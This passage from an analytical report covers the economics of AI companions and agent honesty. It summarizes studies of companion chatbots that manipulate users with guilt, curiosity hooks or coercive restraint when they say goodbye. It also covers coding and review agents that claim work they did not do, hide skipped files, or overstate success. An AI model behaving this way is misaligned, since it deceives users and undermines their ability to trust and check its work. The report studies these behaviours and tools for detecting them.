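The lifetime-value formula underestimates how long users stay in this case because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. First-month churn of 45.5% suggests an average stay of 2.2 months, but the real average is 3.8. A company that relied on the formula would undervalue its new users by about 40%. A company that looked more closely would find that almost all of its long-term customers belong to one small group, and would have a good reason to design the app around that group.

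These numbers are invented, and MiniMax has not published the data needed to check them against Talkie. Some regular Talkie users may simply enjoy writing stories with fictional characters. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether attachment keeps people using the app or long use makes them attached. An A/B test that gave some users a warmer character and tracked payments for a year could settle this.

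### xAI, Meta and OpenAI

General-purpose AI companies can enter this market more easily because they already have users and can pay for computing from other revenue. A companion feature also doesn't have to make money directly if it keeps people subscribed. Suppose a general chatbot earns a margin of $8 a month from each subscriber and loses 5% of its subscribers each month. The average subscriber would bring in a total margin of $160 before leaving. If a companion feature cut monthly losses to 4%, that total would rise to $200, even if nobody paid extra.

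xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took this route in July 2025, when it added animated companions to its Grok app. The best known is Ani, a flirtatious anime-style character with an affection score that rises as the user talks to it. Higher scores unlock more intimate behavior, so users can earn with time what other apps sell for money. Under a flat fee that looks like a bad bargain for xAI, unless the chase for a higher score keeps people subscribed. How many people pay for Grok because of Ani is not public.

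Meta could profit from emotional attachment without selling subscriptions, because it earns almost all its money from advertising. In 2024 it began letting people create AI characters and chat with them through its social apps. Someone attached to a character could open Instagram more often, giving Meta more chances to show them ads. Meta reports revenue for its social apps as a whole, so the characters' contribution can't be separated out.

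In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised erotica for adults, which was due in the first quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (Thubron, 2026). In March, OpenAI delayed the release and then put it on hold indefinitely. The company told the Financial Times that it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (Android Authority, 2026).

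Staff had objected that the feature could encourage unhealthy attachment and expose minors to sexual content. Investors reportedly thought the extra revenue was small for the risk. OpenAI also had trouble training its models to have conversations it had previously trained them to avoid. Thubron connects the decision to a wider move toward business products, and notes that investors had just seen xAI face bans in some regions after people used Grok to undress real people, including minors, in images.

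The investors' view makes sense given how little companion apps earn compared with ChatGPT. In its best month, Character.AI brought in about as much as 265,000 ChatGPT subscriptions at $20 each, at a time when ChatGPT had more than 50 million individual subscribers. Winning a business of that size would be equivalent to OpenAI gaining about half a percent more subscribers, while a scandal could put off many of its existing customers.

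The hold was still in place on September 6, 2026, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. But the hold covered only sexual content. ChatGPT still remembers its users and lets them choose a warmer personality, and users can grow attached through these features without an adult mode.

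## How companions keep users from leaving, and what users gain or lose

Attached users are a companion app's best long-term customers, so its developer has a reason to care about moments when they might leave. Many conversations end with one, when the user says goodbye. In a study of three companion apps, nearly a quarter of users told the chatbot they were leaving, and they were more likely to do so after a long conversation. A goodbye gives the app a chance to reply before the user leaves, which a news site doesn't get when a reader closes it.

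### Two hundred goodbyes on each of six apps

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) examines how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. In an audit first published in 2025, De Freitas and two co-authors held 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and classified the reply. They counted a reply as emotionally manipulative if it used at least one of six tactics.

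| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that being left will hurt it | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that push the user to answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss by leaving | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | Writes as if the user needs permission to leave, for example by describing a grab at the arm | 13% |
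| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as though the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of the goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. These five apps average 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, never did so in 200 goodbyes. The researchers left it out of the average, which would otherwise be about 31%. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), that the number was much larger than his team had expected.

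Flourish's developers designed it for mental health and wellness, and the researchers think this purpose explains the difference. Flourish shows that a companion can respond politely when people leave, but one app is weak evidence that purpose is the cause. The researchers also tested the apps in different ways. They reached Flourish and Chai, the two apps with the lowest rates, through programming interfaces. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, they talked to randomly chosen popular characters. A character such as a possessive boyfriend may try to keep users from leaving because someone wrote him that way.

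We can't tell from the audit whether any company wanted these replies. Developers may have instructed the chatbots to write them, training for engagement may have favored them, or the models may have learned them from romantic fiction. Chai doesn't fit the second explanation well, because it trained its chatbot on whether users kept writing, yet had the lowest rate of the five.

### "One more thing"

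To measure the effect on users, the researchers paid 1,161 American adults to talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie. Each participant then said goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of these replies, imagined that the reply came from an app they used, and rated how likely they would be to quit the app. The last column of the table gives their ratings.

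| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

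Every tactic kept people longer than the friendly farewell. The most effective was hinting at something left unsaid, as when Jessie mentioned wanting to say "one more thing" before the user went. This tactic produced the 14-fold increase in messages cited in the study's publicity. In absolute terms, the difference was about three messages and 82 seconds. The ratio is so large because hardly anyone writes anything after a normal goodbye.

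Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five tactics. Anger did not explain the extra time people spent, which suggests that their replies were short and irritated. Enjoyment explained none of the effects. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who got the hint were more curious than those who got a neutral farewell, but expected no more enjoyment from continuing. So the extra minutes, like the extra searches during the Bing bug, are not evidence that the product served users better.

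The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many people were simply being polite. One participant kept reassuring Jessie after it said it feared being left alone again.

The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't need an emotional bond. Appeals to pity may need one. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that a companion that seems distressed makes people want to look after it. If so, a man who has talked to Mia every night for a year would have to give up his own comfort to leave, and also abandon someone who seems to need him.

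If this is right, needy goodbyes should work better on attached users, but no one has tested that. Among people who had just started talking to Jessie, guilt explained none of the effect, and the needy reply kept them for less time than any other tactic.

### The tactic that costs nothing

The last column of the table matters most for market discipline. Coercive restraint raised the intention to quit from 46 to 74, and emotional neglect raised it to 70. Both also made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to hold the company legally liable. A manager who tracked only message counts would keep these replies, but might well remove them after looking at cancellations.

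People who read the hint found it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more likely than the neutral group to say that they would quit, warn others or hold the company liable. Market pressure could therefore remove the crudest goodbyes while leaving the most effective one in place.

This conclusion depends on what people said about a fictional app after reading a single exchange. The neutral goodbye also produced a score of 46, so many participants were half inclined to quit an app they had never used. They never found out what the "one more thing" was, and someone who has stayed up for it on ten evenings and heard nothing interesting may feel differently. De Freitas also reports that curiosity does less to keep people chatting when they believe the chatbot is trying to manipulate them, so the hint may become less effective as users learn to recognize it.

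No one has shown that the hint makes money, either. The experiment covered only one session, and OpenAI has not said how dropping similar teasers affected ChatGPT use.

The audit gives some reason to doubt that companies had carefully tuned their goodbyes. The hint appeared in only about 58 of the 1,000 goodbyes on the five apps, while emotional neglect, which kept people for less time and put them off more, appeared in about 79. A company that had tested every tactic for engagement would probably have used the hint more often than emotional neglect.

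De Freitas was still citing the study as a preprint in 2026, and it seems no one has independently replicated it. The closest study is *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), in which another team examined the interfaces of five popular companion apps. They found substantial use of dark patterns, designs that steer people against their own interests, and many features borrowed from games. These findings fit the audit, but the team did not retest the goodbyes.

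### When Replika changed its companions

Companies can also make a companion less engaging, and Replika's experience in 2023 shows why attached users may fight such a change. On February 3, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

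Replika strengthened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. The feature had been part of a subscription that cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Companions that used to flirt back now answered, "let's change the subject".

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues analyzed 12,793 posts made in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023.

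| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.1%) | 321 (3.3%) |
| Posts with phrases suggesting mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

Forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. The researchers found no similar rise in negativity in the same weeks of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused the rise. The posts can't show how common the distress was among all users, since contented people had less reason to write. The software that sorted the posts also made mistakes. The researchers read 100 posts it had labeled as sad and found that 65 clearly expressed sadness, and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion.

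"Loss" is a surprising word, because users kept their accounts and could still talk to their companions. But *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) notes in a review of this research that some users concluded the companion was no longer the same entity. De Freitas and colleagues call this identity discontinuity. People recognize someone as the same person largely by their character and how they treat others. If a woman's husband suddenly met every affectionate remark with "let's change the subject", he would seem to her like a different person.

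The researchers tested this explanation on 320 users of companion apps, who imagined an update and rated how much they would mourn their original companion. The average rating was 8 out of 100 when the update changed nothing and 51 when it made the companion cold and uninterested in the user. The latter fell to 39 if the company offered to bring the old version back.

Users can feel a sense of loss even when a companion improves. In another experiment, 302 users imagined a companion that could now talk with thousands more people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. They agreed that it was technically more capable, but gave it a mourning score of 40, compared with 21 for a companion that only got better at understanding language.

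In a survey, 120 Replika users expected to be about as disappointed by losing Replika as by losing their favorite app or car. But they expected to mourn Replika more than any other product in the survey, and only the loss of a pet scored higher on mourning. The researchers recruited them through Replika's official forums with the help of its chief executive, so they were probably unusually devoted users.

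On March 24, Replika let people who had joined before February 1 restore their original companions, including erotic role-play. Market discipline relies on pressure from customers, and Replika's customers had pressed it to bring back the behavior it had restricted. OpenAI met similar resistance when it replaced GPT-4o. The Decoder's article *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes an analysis of 1,482 protest posts in which users grieved for the model as they might for a dead friend.

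A harmful behavior is hard to remove once people are attached to it. The users who depend on it most suffer most from the change and have the strongest reason to complain. Offering the old version back eases their grief but also brings back any harm it was causing. A gentler ending might help, but *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that no platform has deliberately designed one.

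It isn't known how many subscribers Replika lost. Users who posted about refunds did not necessarily receive them, and some of the angriest users may have stayed because they hoped to get their companion back.

### Do companions make people less lonely?

Experiments suggest that one benefit of companions is short-term relief from loneliness. De Freitas's review describes experiments he ran with other colleagues, in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. The relief came mainly from feeling heard. Over a week of daily use, people felt less lonely after each conversation, but the relief did not build up.

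Longer trials give different answers, depending partly on what the researchers compared the chatbot with.

- **Compared with no app.** In a six-week trial published in 2026, college students who used a companion designed for wellness had better well-being than students without it. They also felt more connected to their university. De Freitas was one of the authors.
- **Compared with word games.** Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to talk with a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming.
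- **Compared with another person.** In a 2026 trial by Li, Folk and colleagues, people texted daily with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen peer. The chatbot reduced loneliness less. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, however, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

An AI companion may be better than nothing for some people, but it has not clearly helped more than a pleasant hobby and probably helps less than another person. The month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues also found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

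For a few people the benefit may be much larger. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so we can't know what would have happened without Replika. But their reports are a good reason not to treat attachment as harmful in itself.

Temporary relief also suits a subscription business. A man who feels better after talking to Mia but is just as lonely the next evening has a reason to come back every day. If the app helped him make friends, he might cancel. None of these trials shows that a company has designed its product to keep users lonely, but a developer that measured only retention would count his continued use as a success even though he was still lonely.

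### A month of ChatGPT for 981 people

Many warnings about companions rest on the finding that heavy users are worse off. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a month-long study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports this as a correlation. It also reports a randomized experiment, which supports different conclusions. The researchers asked the 981 participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

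The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice. They also assigned a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic). People in the expressive-voice group used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 minutes for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text.

Across these versions, more time with the chatbot was not associated with worse outcomes. Among people with similar usage, both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who could discuss anything, but they were also slightly less dependent, the opposite of what one might expect if intimate conversation created dependence.

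These differences were all small. They are also less certain than you might expect from a randomized study, because the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the assigned version had itself changed. Two people who both talk for six minutes a day may not be comparable if one does so because of an appealing voice and the other despite having only text.

People who chose to talk to ChatGPT for longer tended to be lonelier, spend less time with other people, and show more dependence and compulsive use. The researchers controlled for people's earlier scores on each measure, so the pattern isn't simply that lonely people signed up and talked a lot. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week could have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup.

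Loneliness fell slightly on average during the month, and so did socializing. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they can't say whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused either change. Most participants had never used a companion app. Participants typically used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, far less than the hours some people spend on Character.AI, so we can learn little from the study about the people most attached to a companion.

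Newer studies also leave cause and effect uncertain. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being, because people who use companions spend less time with other people. Companions could plausibly cause harm this way, but people may also turn to one after their friends have moved away. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes a study that used social media posts to compare people's mental health before and after they started using a companion. This design gives stronger evidence of cause than a simple correlation, but weaker evidence than random assignment. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, said that the effects of these systems on people are not yet known.

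A company that runs an AI companion could learn more than any of these researchers. It could give randomly chosen heavy users a lower daily message limit for several months, then ask them about their loneliness and friendships and record who canceled.

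## AI agents that report work they did not do

Replika's users fought to get their old companions back, but hardly anyone would campaign for an agent that skips files and hides it. Users who catch an agent overstating its work are annoyed and want it to stop. The behavior can still persist because checking a report takes time and money, and users often have a sensible reason not to check.

### False reports and other failures

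Suppose a manager asks an agent to check 100 contracts for missing signatures, and the agent opens only 60 of them. Its report could go wrong in several ways.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Honest failure | "I checked 60 of the 100 contracts. The other 40 still need a review." |
| Silent omission | "Three contracts lack signatures," with no mention of the 40 unread contracts |
| Overclaiming | "I checked all 100 contracts. Three lack signatures." |
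| Hallucination | "Contract 12 lacks a signature," although the agent opened contract 12 and the signature is there |

Hallucination and overclaiming both produce false statements, but the manager can catch the hallucination by opening contract 12, while she has to check the agent's log of its actions to catch the overclaim. Smyth and colleagues make the same distinction, treating a hallucination as a statement that conflicts with the source material or the outside world.

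An agent can give a correct result and still overstate the work it did. Suppose a manager asks an agent to find which of 100 contracts lack signatures. The agent reads 60, lists three as unsigned, and says it checked all 100. If the 40 it didn't read are all signed, the list is correct, but the claim to have checked 100 is still false. The manager may then trust the agent with something more important.

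An agent that skips work without saying so can mislead a user as badly as one that falsely claims to have done it. Someone who asks for a review of 100 contracts will usually assume the agent read them all unless it says otherwise.

### Five file reviews

The file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues, from September 2026, used a test called OverclaimBench. It has five tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a review of a company's computing infrastructure, a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a planning brief based on 519 documents. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files. One defect was a fraud alarm with its response switched off.

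The 12 models each attempted every task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. The commercial models worked inside their developers' own software, as they would for a customer. The prompts asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review, so an agent that did not mention unread files failed to answer part of the request.

The researchers used a lenient test of whether an agent had read a file. They counted a file as "touched" if the agent's tools had returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. One such line from a 300-line file was enough, but a list of file names was not. Software applied this test to the logs without any AI judgment.

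An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's finished report with the list of touched and untouched files. It decided whether the agent had claimed a full review, admitted leaving files untouched, or not mentioned them. The judge did not see the log, so it could not affect which files counted as touched. In a separate step, the same model checked which planted defects each report described.

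| Outcome | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Agent left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Agent left files unread and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Agent left files unread and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they misled the user, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the unread files. These cases made up about 55% of all runs.

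A false claim of a full review was associated with about 1.8 times the rate of missed defects, but it did not cause the misses. Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read all the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read those lines and only 1.8% when they had not. The false claim removes the user's reason to look for missed defects.

Agents that admitted they hadn't reviewed every file missed the most defects, partly because agents were more likely to be honest in the proof review, where defects were especially hard to find. Users of the honest agents at least knew that some files still needed a review. But a customer who compared agents only by the defects they found could prefer one that lies about its coverage to one that admits it stopped early.

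Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so users could infer almost nothing from that claim about how much an agent had read.

Every model misled the user in most of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but it did not disclose the missing work in another 66%. A company could therefore sharply reduce explicit false claims and still mislead users in most incomplete runs.

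### More thorough work, but not more honest reports

One possible remedy is to have an agent split a long review among subagents, other agents that each review a share of the files. Smyth and colleagues tested this in another 1,200 runs with six models, requiring subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the other half.

With subagents, the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among the reviews that still had gaps, the share that misled the user about what was missing also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%. But far fewer reviews had gaps, so agents misled the user less often overall. By the paper's counts, they did so in about 31% of all runs with subagents, compared with 46% without them.

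An agent can also read a file and falsely claim to have checked it. The researchers gave a model a proof with a faulty step and asked it to sign off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if the file contained the usual argument, and claimed to have checked the proof line by line. The lenient test would count that file as touched, so the results above don't include this kind of false claim.

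The rates apply to long, tedious reviews, so a rate of two-thirds does not mean that an agent asked to summarize two documents would skip one that often. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They did most of the design work with Claude Opus, which may have made the test harder for that model.

### Why training might favor a false report

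Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations for overclaiming, but they did not test either one.

Training may reward agents for reports that look successful. If a grader sees only the final report, "I checked all 100 contracts" may score higher than "I checked 60". OpenAI gave this explanation when its o3 model made false claims about its own actions. Reward models can give flattery high scores for a similar reason.

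Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Finishing the job and claiming to have finished it would then earn the same reward every time. The difference would appear only when a customer assigned a job long enough for the agent to stop early.

OpenAI tried to correct o3's behavior by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. Nobody has tested the same models without this training, so it may have helped, but it did not solve the problem.

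### False claims in real coding sessions

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) examines reports from ordinary work. The researchers took one report from each of 435 sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection of logs that programmers agreed to share, and compared its claims with the log. In 162 reports (37.24%), they found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the log contradicted or that went further than the log supported. Fifty-seven reports had three or more such claims.

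This category is broader than overclaiming because it includes wrong counts and mistaken explanations of why something broke. But it excludes cases where the agent says nothing, so the figure can't be compared directly with OverclaimBench's results.

Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The agent had overstated its success in 69.3% of them.

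Many of these agents had done real work. In one session, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy". It had run a health check, but on an older version, and the new one had not started. In another, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it should start normally. It froze the next time the user tried it. A user who glanced at either log would have seen a passing test, which is more convincing than a claim of success alone.

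Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more turns from the user and 12.71 minutes. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes. The minutes cover the agent's recorded response and working time, not the time a person spent on the problem. They also include work the agent should already have done, so some of that time would have been necessary even with an honest report.

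Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages during these exchanges, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Some of this was probably frustration that the software still did not work, but the agents had also told users that it did.

### Catching false claims automatically

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the log. It breaks the report into checkable claims, looks for evidence for each one, and flags those that the log doesn't support. The researchers gave it the categories of error they had found in the challenged claims, so it looks for errors such as a test of the wrong version.

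They compared it with the same model given only a simple request to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims it flagged (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Share of its flags that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

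F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FaithDetector's headline score of 93.06% is a macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for unfaithful claims (88.91%) and faithful claims (97.21%). The average therefore slightly overstates how well the detector catches unfaithful claims. It would miss about 13 out of 100 of them, and about one in 11 of its warnings would be a false alarm.

That is still much better than the simple request, which missed 40 in 100. The researchers caution that their labels may share some of the detector's mistakes. They also tested the detector only on public software projects, and a company's private systems could be harder to check.

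### What programmers object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 coding sessions for complaints and found 16,118 episodes in which a programmer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate reports of the agent's own work made up 22.58% of these episodes. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of problems fell, so false reports may not have become more common.

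Agents rarely corrected themselves. Across all kinds of fault, the logs showed a resolution in 9.33% of episodes. The agent fixed the problem after the user objected in 91.49% of those episodes, and unprompted in 2.99%. The study understates self-correction because its data leave out mistakes that agents fixed before anyone complained.

Together, the two studies of real sessions suggest that many false claims draw no objection from users. Tang and colleagues recorded about 3,600 objections to false reports, or 18 for every 100 sessions. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37 of every 100 reports, even though they looked at only one report per session. The comparison is rough because the studies used different definitions and partly different logs. Some users may also have noticed an error and fixed it without objecting.

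### What users say about delegating

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for a wider range of failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. They sorted users' complaints into 23 categories in seven groups: misreporting, exceeding the user's permission, poor social behavior such as flattery, gaming a measure of success, ignoring instructions or plans, wasting resources or stopping early, and exposing private information.

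Of the 6,623 complaints, 679 (10.3%) were about agents reporting actions they never took, the fourth most common category. One user learned that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise. Another described a customer support agent that marked tickets as resolved before customers confirmed that their problems were fixed. A company that charged for each ticket marked as resolved would earn money from that mistake.

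People post about the failures they notice and find annoying, so Reddit is a poor guide to how often agents fail. The researchers therefore asked 73 experienced users to read descriptions of failures and rate how serious and how easy to notice each one was. Across the 23 categories, users tended to consider the more serious failures harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). They rated false reports of completed actions as both serious and hard to notice.

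Users who had experienced misreporting commonly responded by checking the agent's work themselves. Participants who had experienced a failure of any kind were also more willing to delegate again than those who only imagined it. This may mean people learn to manage an unreliable agent, but the researchers recruited frequent users, so anyone who had given up on agents after a bad experience was unlikely to take part.

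A user who starts checking all of the agent's work keeps paying for the agent while doing part of its job, so the developer's revenue can stay the same even after the user notices the false reports.

### When a check is worth its cost

Users don't have to be careless to accept a false report. A check is worth making only if:

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the report contains a false claim, L is the loss the user avoids by finding it, and c is the verification cost. The formula assumes that a check always finds the false claim.

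Suppose the manager thinks there is a 30% chance that the contract report is false, and a proper check would cost $10 of her time. Checking is worthwhile if a missed signature would cost her more than about $33, because 30% of $33 is about $10. She should accept the report if the loss would be $20, since checking would save only $6 on average, but she should check if the loss would be $200, since that would save an average of $60.

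If she assigns 1,000 of the $20 jobs in a year, about 300 reports will be false, and they will cost her about $6,000. Checking all 1,000 reports would cost $10,000, so she is right not to check. The developer therefore never hears about the 300 false reports, and market discipline fails even though she is losing money.

She also has to guess the chance of a false claim. If she believes it is 3% when it is really 30%, she will skip the check on a $200 job too, because checking seems to save only $6. She can correct her guess by checking some reports, but she has no reason to start while her guess is low. An agent that always sounds sure can keep her guess too low for a long time, which is part of what makes its review a credence good.

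Spot checks take less work, but they mainly catch large gaps. If the agent skipped 40 of the 100 contracts, looking up five random contracts in the log would reveal a gap about 93% of the time. If it skipped only three, the same check would reveal a gap about 14% of the time.

The person who could check a report may not be the one who bears the loss if it is wrong. For example, an employee may have to stay late to check it, while most of the loss from a mistake would fall on her employer. For her, L is small even when the company has a lot at stake.

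There is little direct evidence on how often people check an agent's work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked technical workers about their review practices in a survey early that year but did not include the answers in its published analysis. The closest figure comes from research on SWE-chat that Tang and colleagues cite, in which users pushed back against the agent's output in 41% of turns. That figure doesn't measure how often users checked, because a user may object to something obvious without opening the log, or check carefully and find nothing to object to.

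### Feeling faster and being faster

Users decide whether to keep an agent partly by how much they think it helps, and they can be badly wrong. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

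That result is now out of date because the tools have improved a great deal. In February, METR (2026) published a follow-up that began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for programmers from the original trial and 4% for new recruits, but the margins of error for both groups included no effect.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 12% saving on tasks that programmers had expected AI to speed up substantially, compared with 6% overall, which suggests that they had some idea of where AI would help.

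The 349 technical workers in METR's later survey gave much higher estimates, with the median respondent claiming to work three times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much AI increased the value of their work, which is closer to what an employer cares about. The median reported gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

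The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence because it had to estimate salaries and the answers varied widely. But it suggests that what users would pay depends on the benefit they perceive, and that an unreliable tool can still feel very useful.

This evidence does not show that false reports cause people to overestimate AI. The programmers in the 2025 trial made their forecasts before they started the tasks, so an agent's reports on those tasks cannot explain the forecasting error. False reports could still add to overestimation, because a user who believes an agent reviewed 100 contracts will think it saved more time than a user who knows it reviewed 60.

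### Does overclaiming make money?

These studies show that false reports are common in some kinds of work and can hide defects. They do not show that false reports raise revenue, because none of them compared how much customers paid, or how long they stayed, when agents were honest and when they were not.

The argument that false reports benefit the company commercially is also weaker than the one for flattery, because a false report is worth nothing to a user who recognizes it as false. The company can therefore gain only if users don't notice.

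Agents that report work they did not do could plausibly raise engagement or revenue as long as users don't detect the false reports. An agent that reports leaving 40 of 100 contracts unread looks worse than a rival that falsely reports reading all 100, and a manager who can't tell that the rival's report is false may choose the rival.

Developers treat overclaiming as a defect, at least officially. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic measures false completion claims in its tests of new models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors it has found in coding work. Customers who would lose a lot from a false report have the strongest reason to check, so they are the most likely to push developers to fix the problem. If those customers also pay the most, developers have a good reason to listen. A customer with a thousand $20 jobs puts much less pressure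 on developers, because she is better off not finding out whether the reports are false.

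## How subscriptions, usage fees, advertising and pay-per-result change the incentive

How a developer charges affects whether it gains or loses money when its agent skips work. If an agent skips 40 of the 100 contracts it was asked to review, a developer that charges a flat monthly fee saves some computing costs. A developer that charges by the amount of text the agent processes loses revenue on those 40 contracts. A developer that charges for each finished review collects the full price unless somebody notices the omission.

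### Flat subscriptions

A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns more when customers stay for more months. OpenAI presented this as a reason to trust it in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It wrote that it cares more about whether people finish what they came to do than about how long they spend, and that it looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. It argued that people whom ChatGPT really helps will "decide to subscribe for the long haul".

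OpenAI also added reminders to take a break during long sessions. These may help some users, but OpenAI loses little money from them when users pay a flat fee, because long sessions then only add costs.

Flattery and attachment can both keep people subscribed. Attachment probably has the stronger effect, because a user can get compliments from any chatbot but can't take a particular companion to a rival. The cost of serving heavy users limits the gain, as it did with the attached subscriber in the hypothetical companion app.

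A flat fee makes it profitable for a developer if its agent does too little. Suppose reading a contract costs the developer 2 cents, and a customer on a $20 monthly plan orders ten reviews of 100 contracts each month. Full reviews would cost the developer $20, the whole fee. Undertreatment, such as reading only 60 contracts per review, would cut the cost to $12 and leave the developer $8. The saving lasts only until the customer finds out and cancels. None of the studies of overclaiming found that a developer had made its agents stop early to save money.

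### Usage fees

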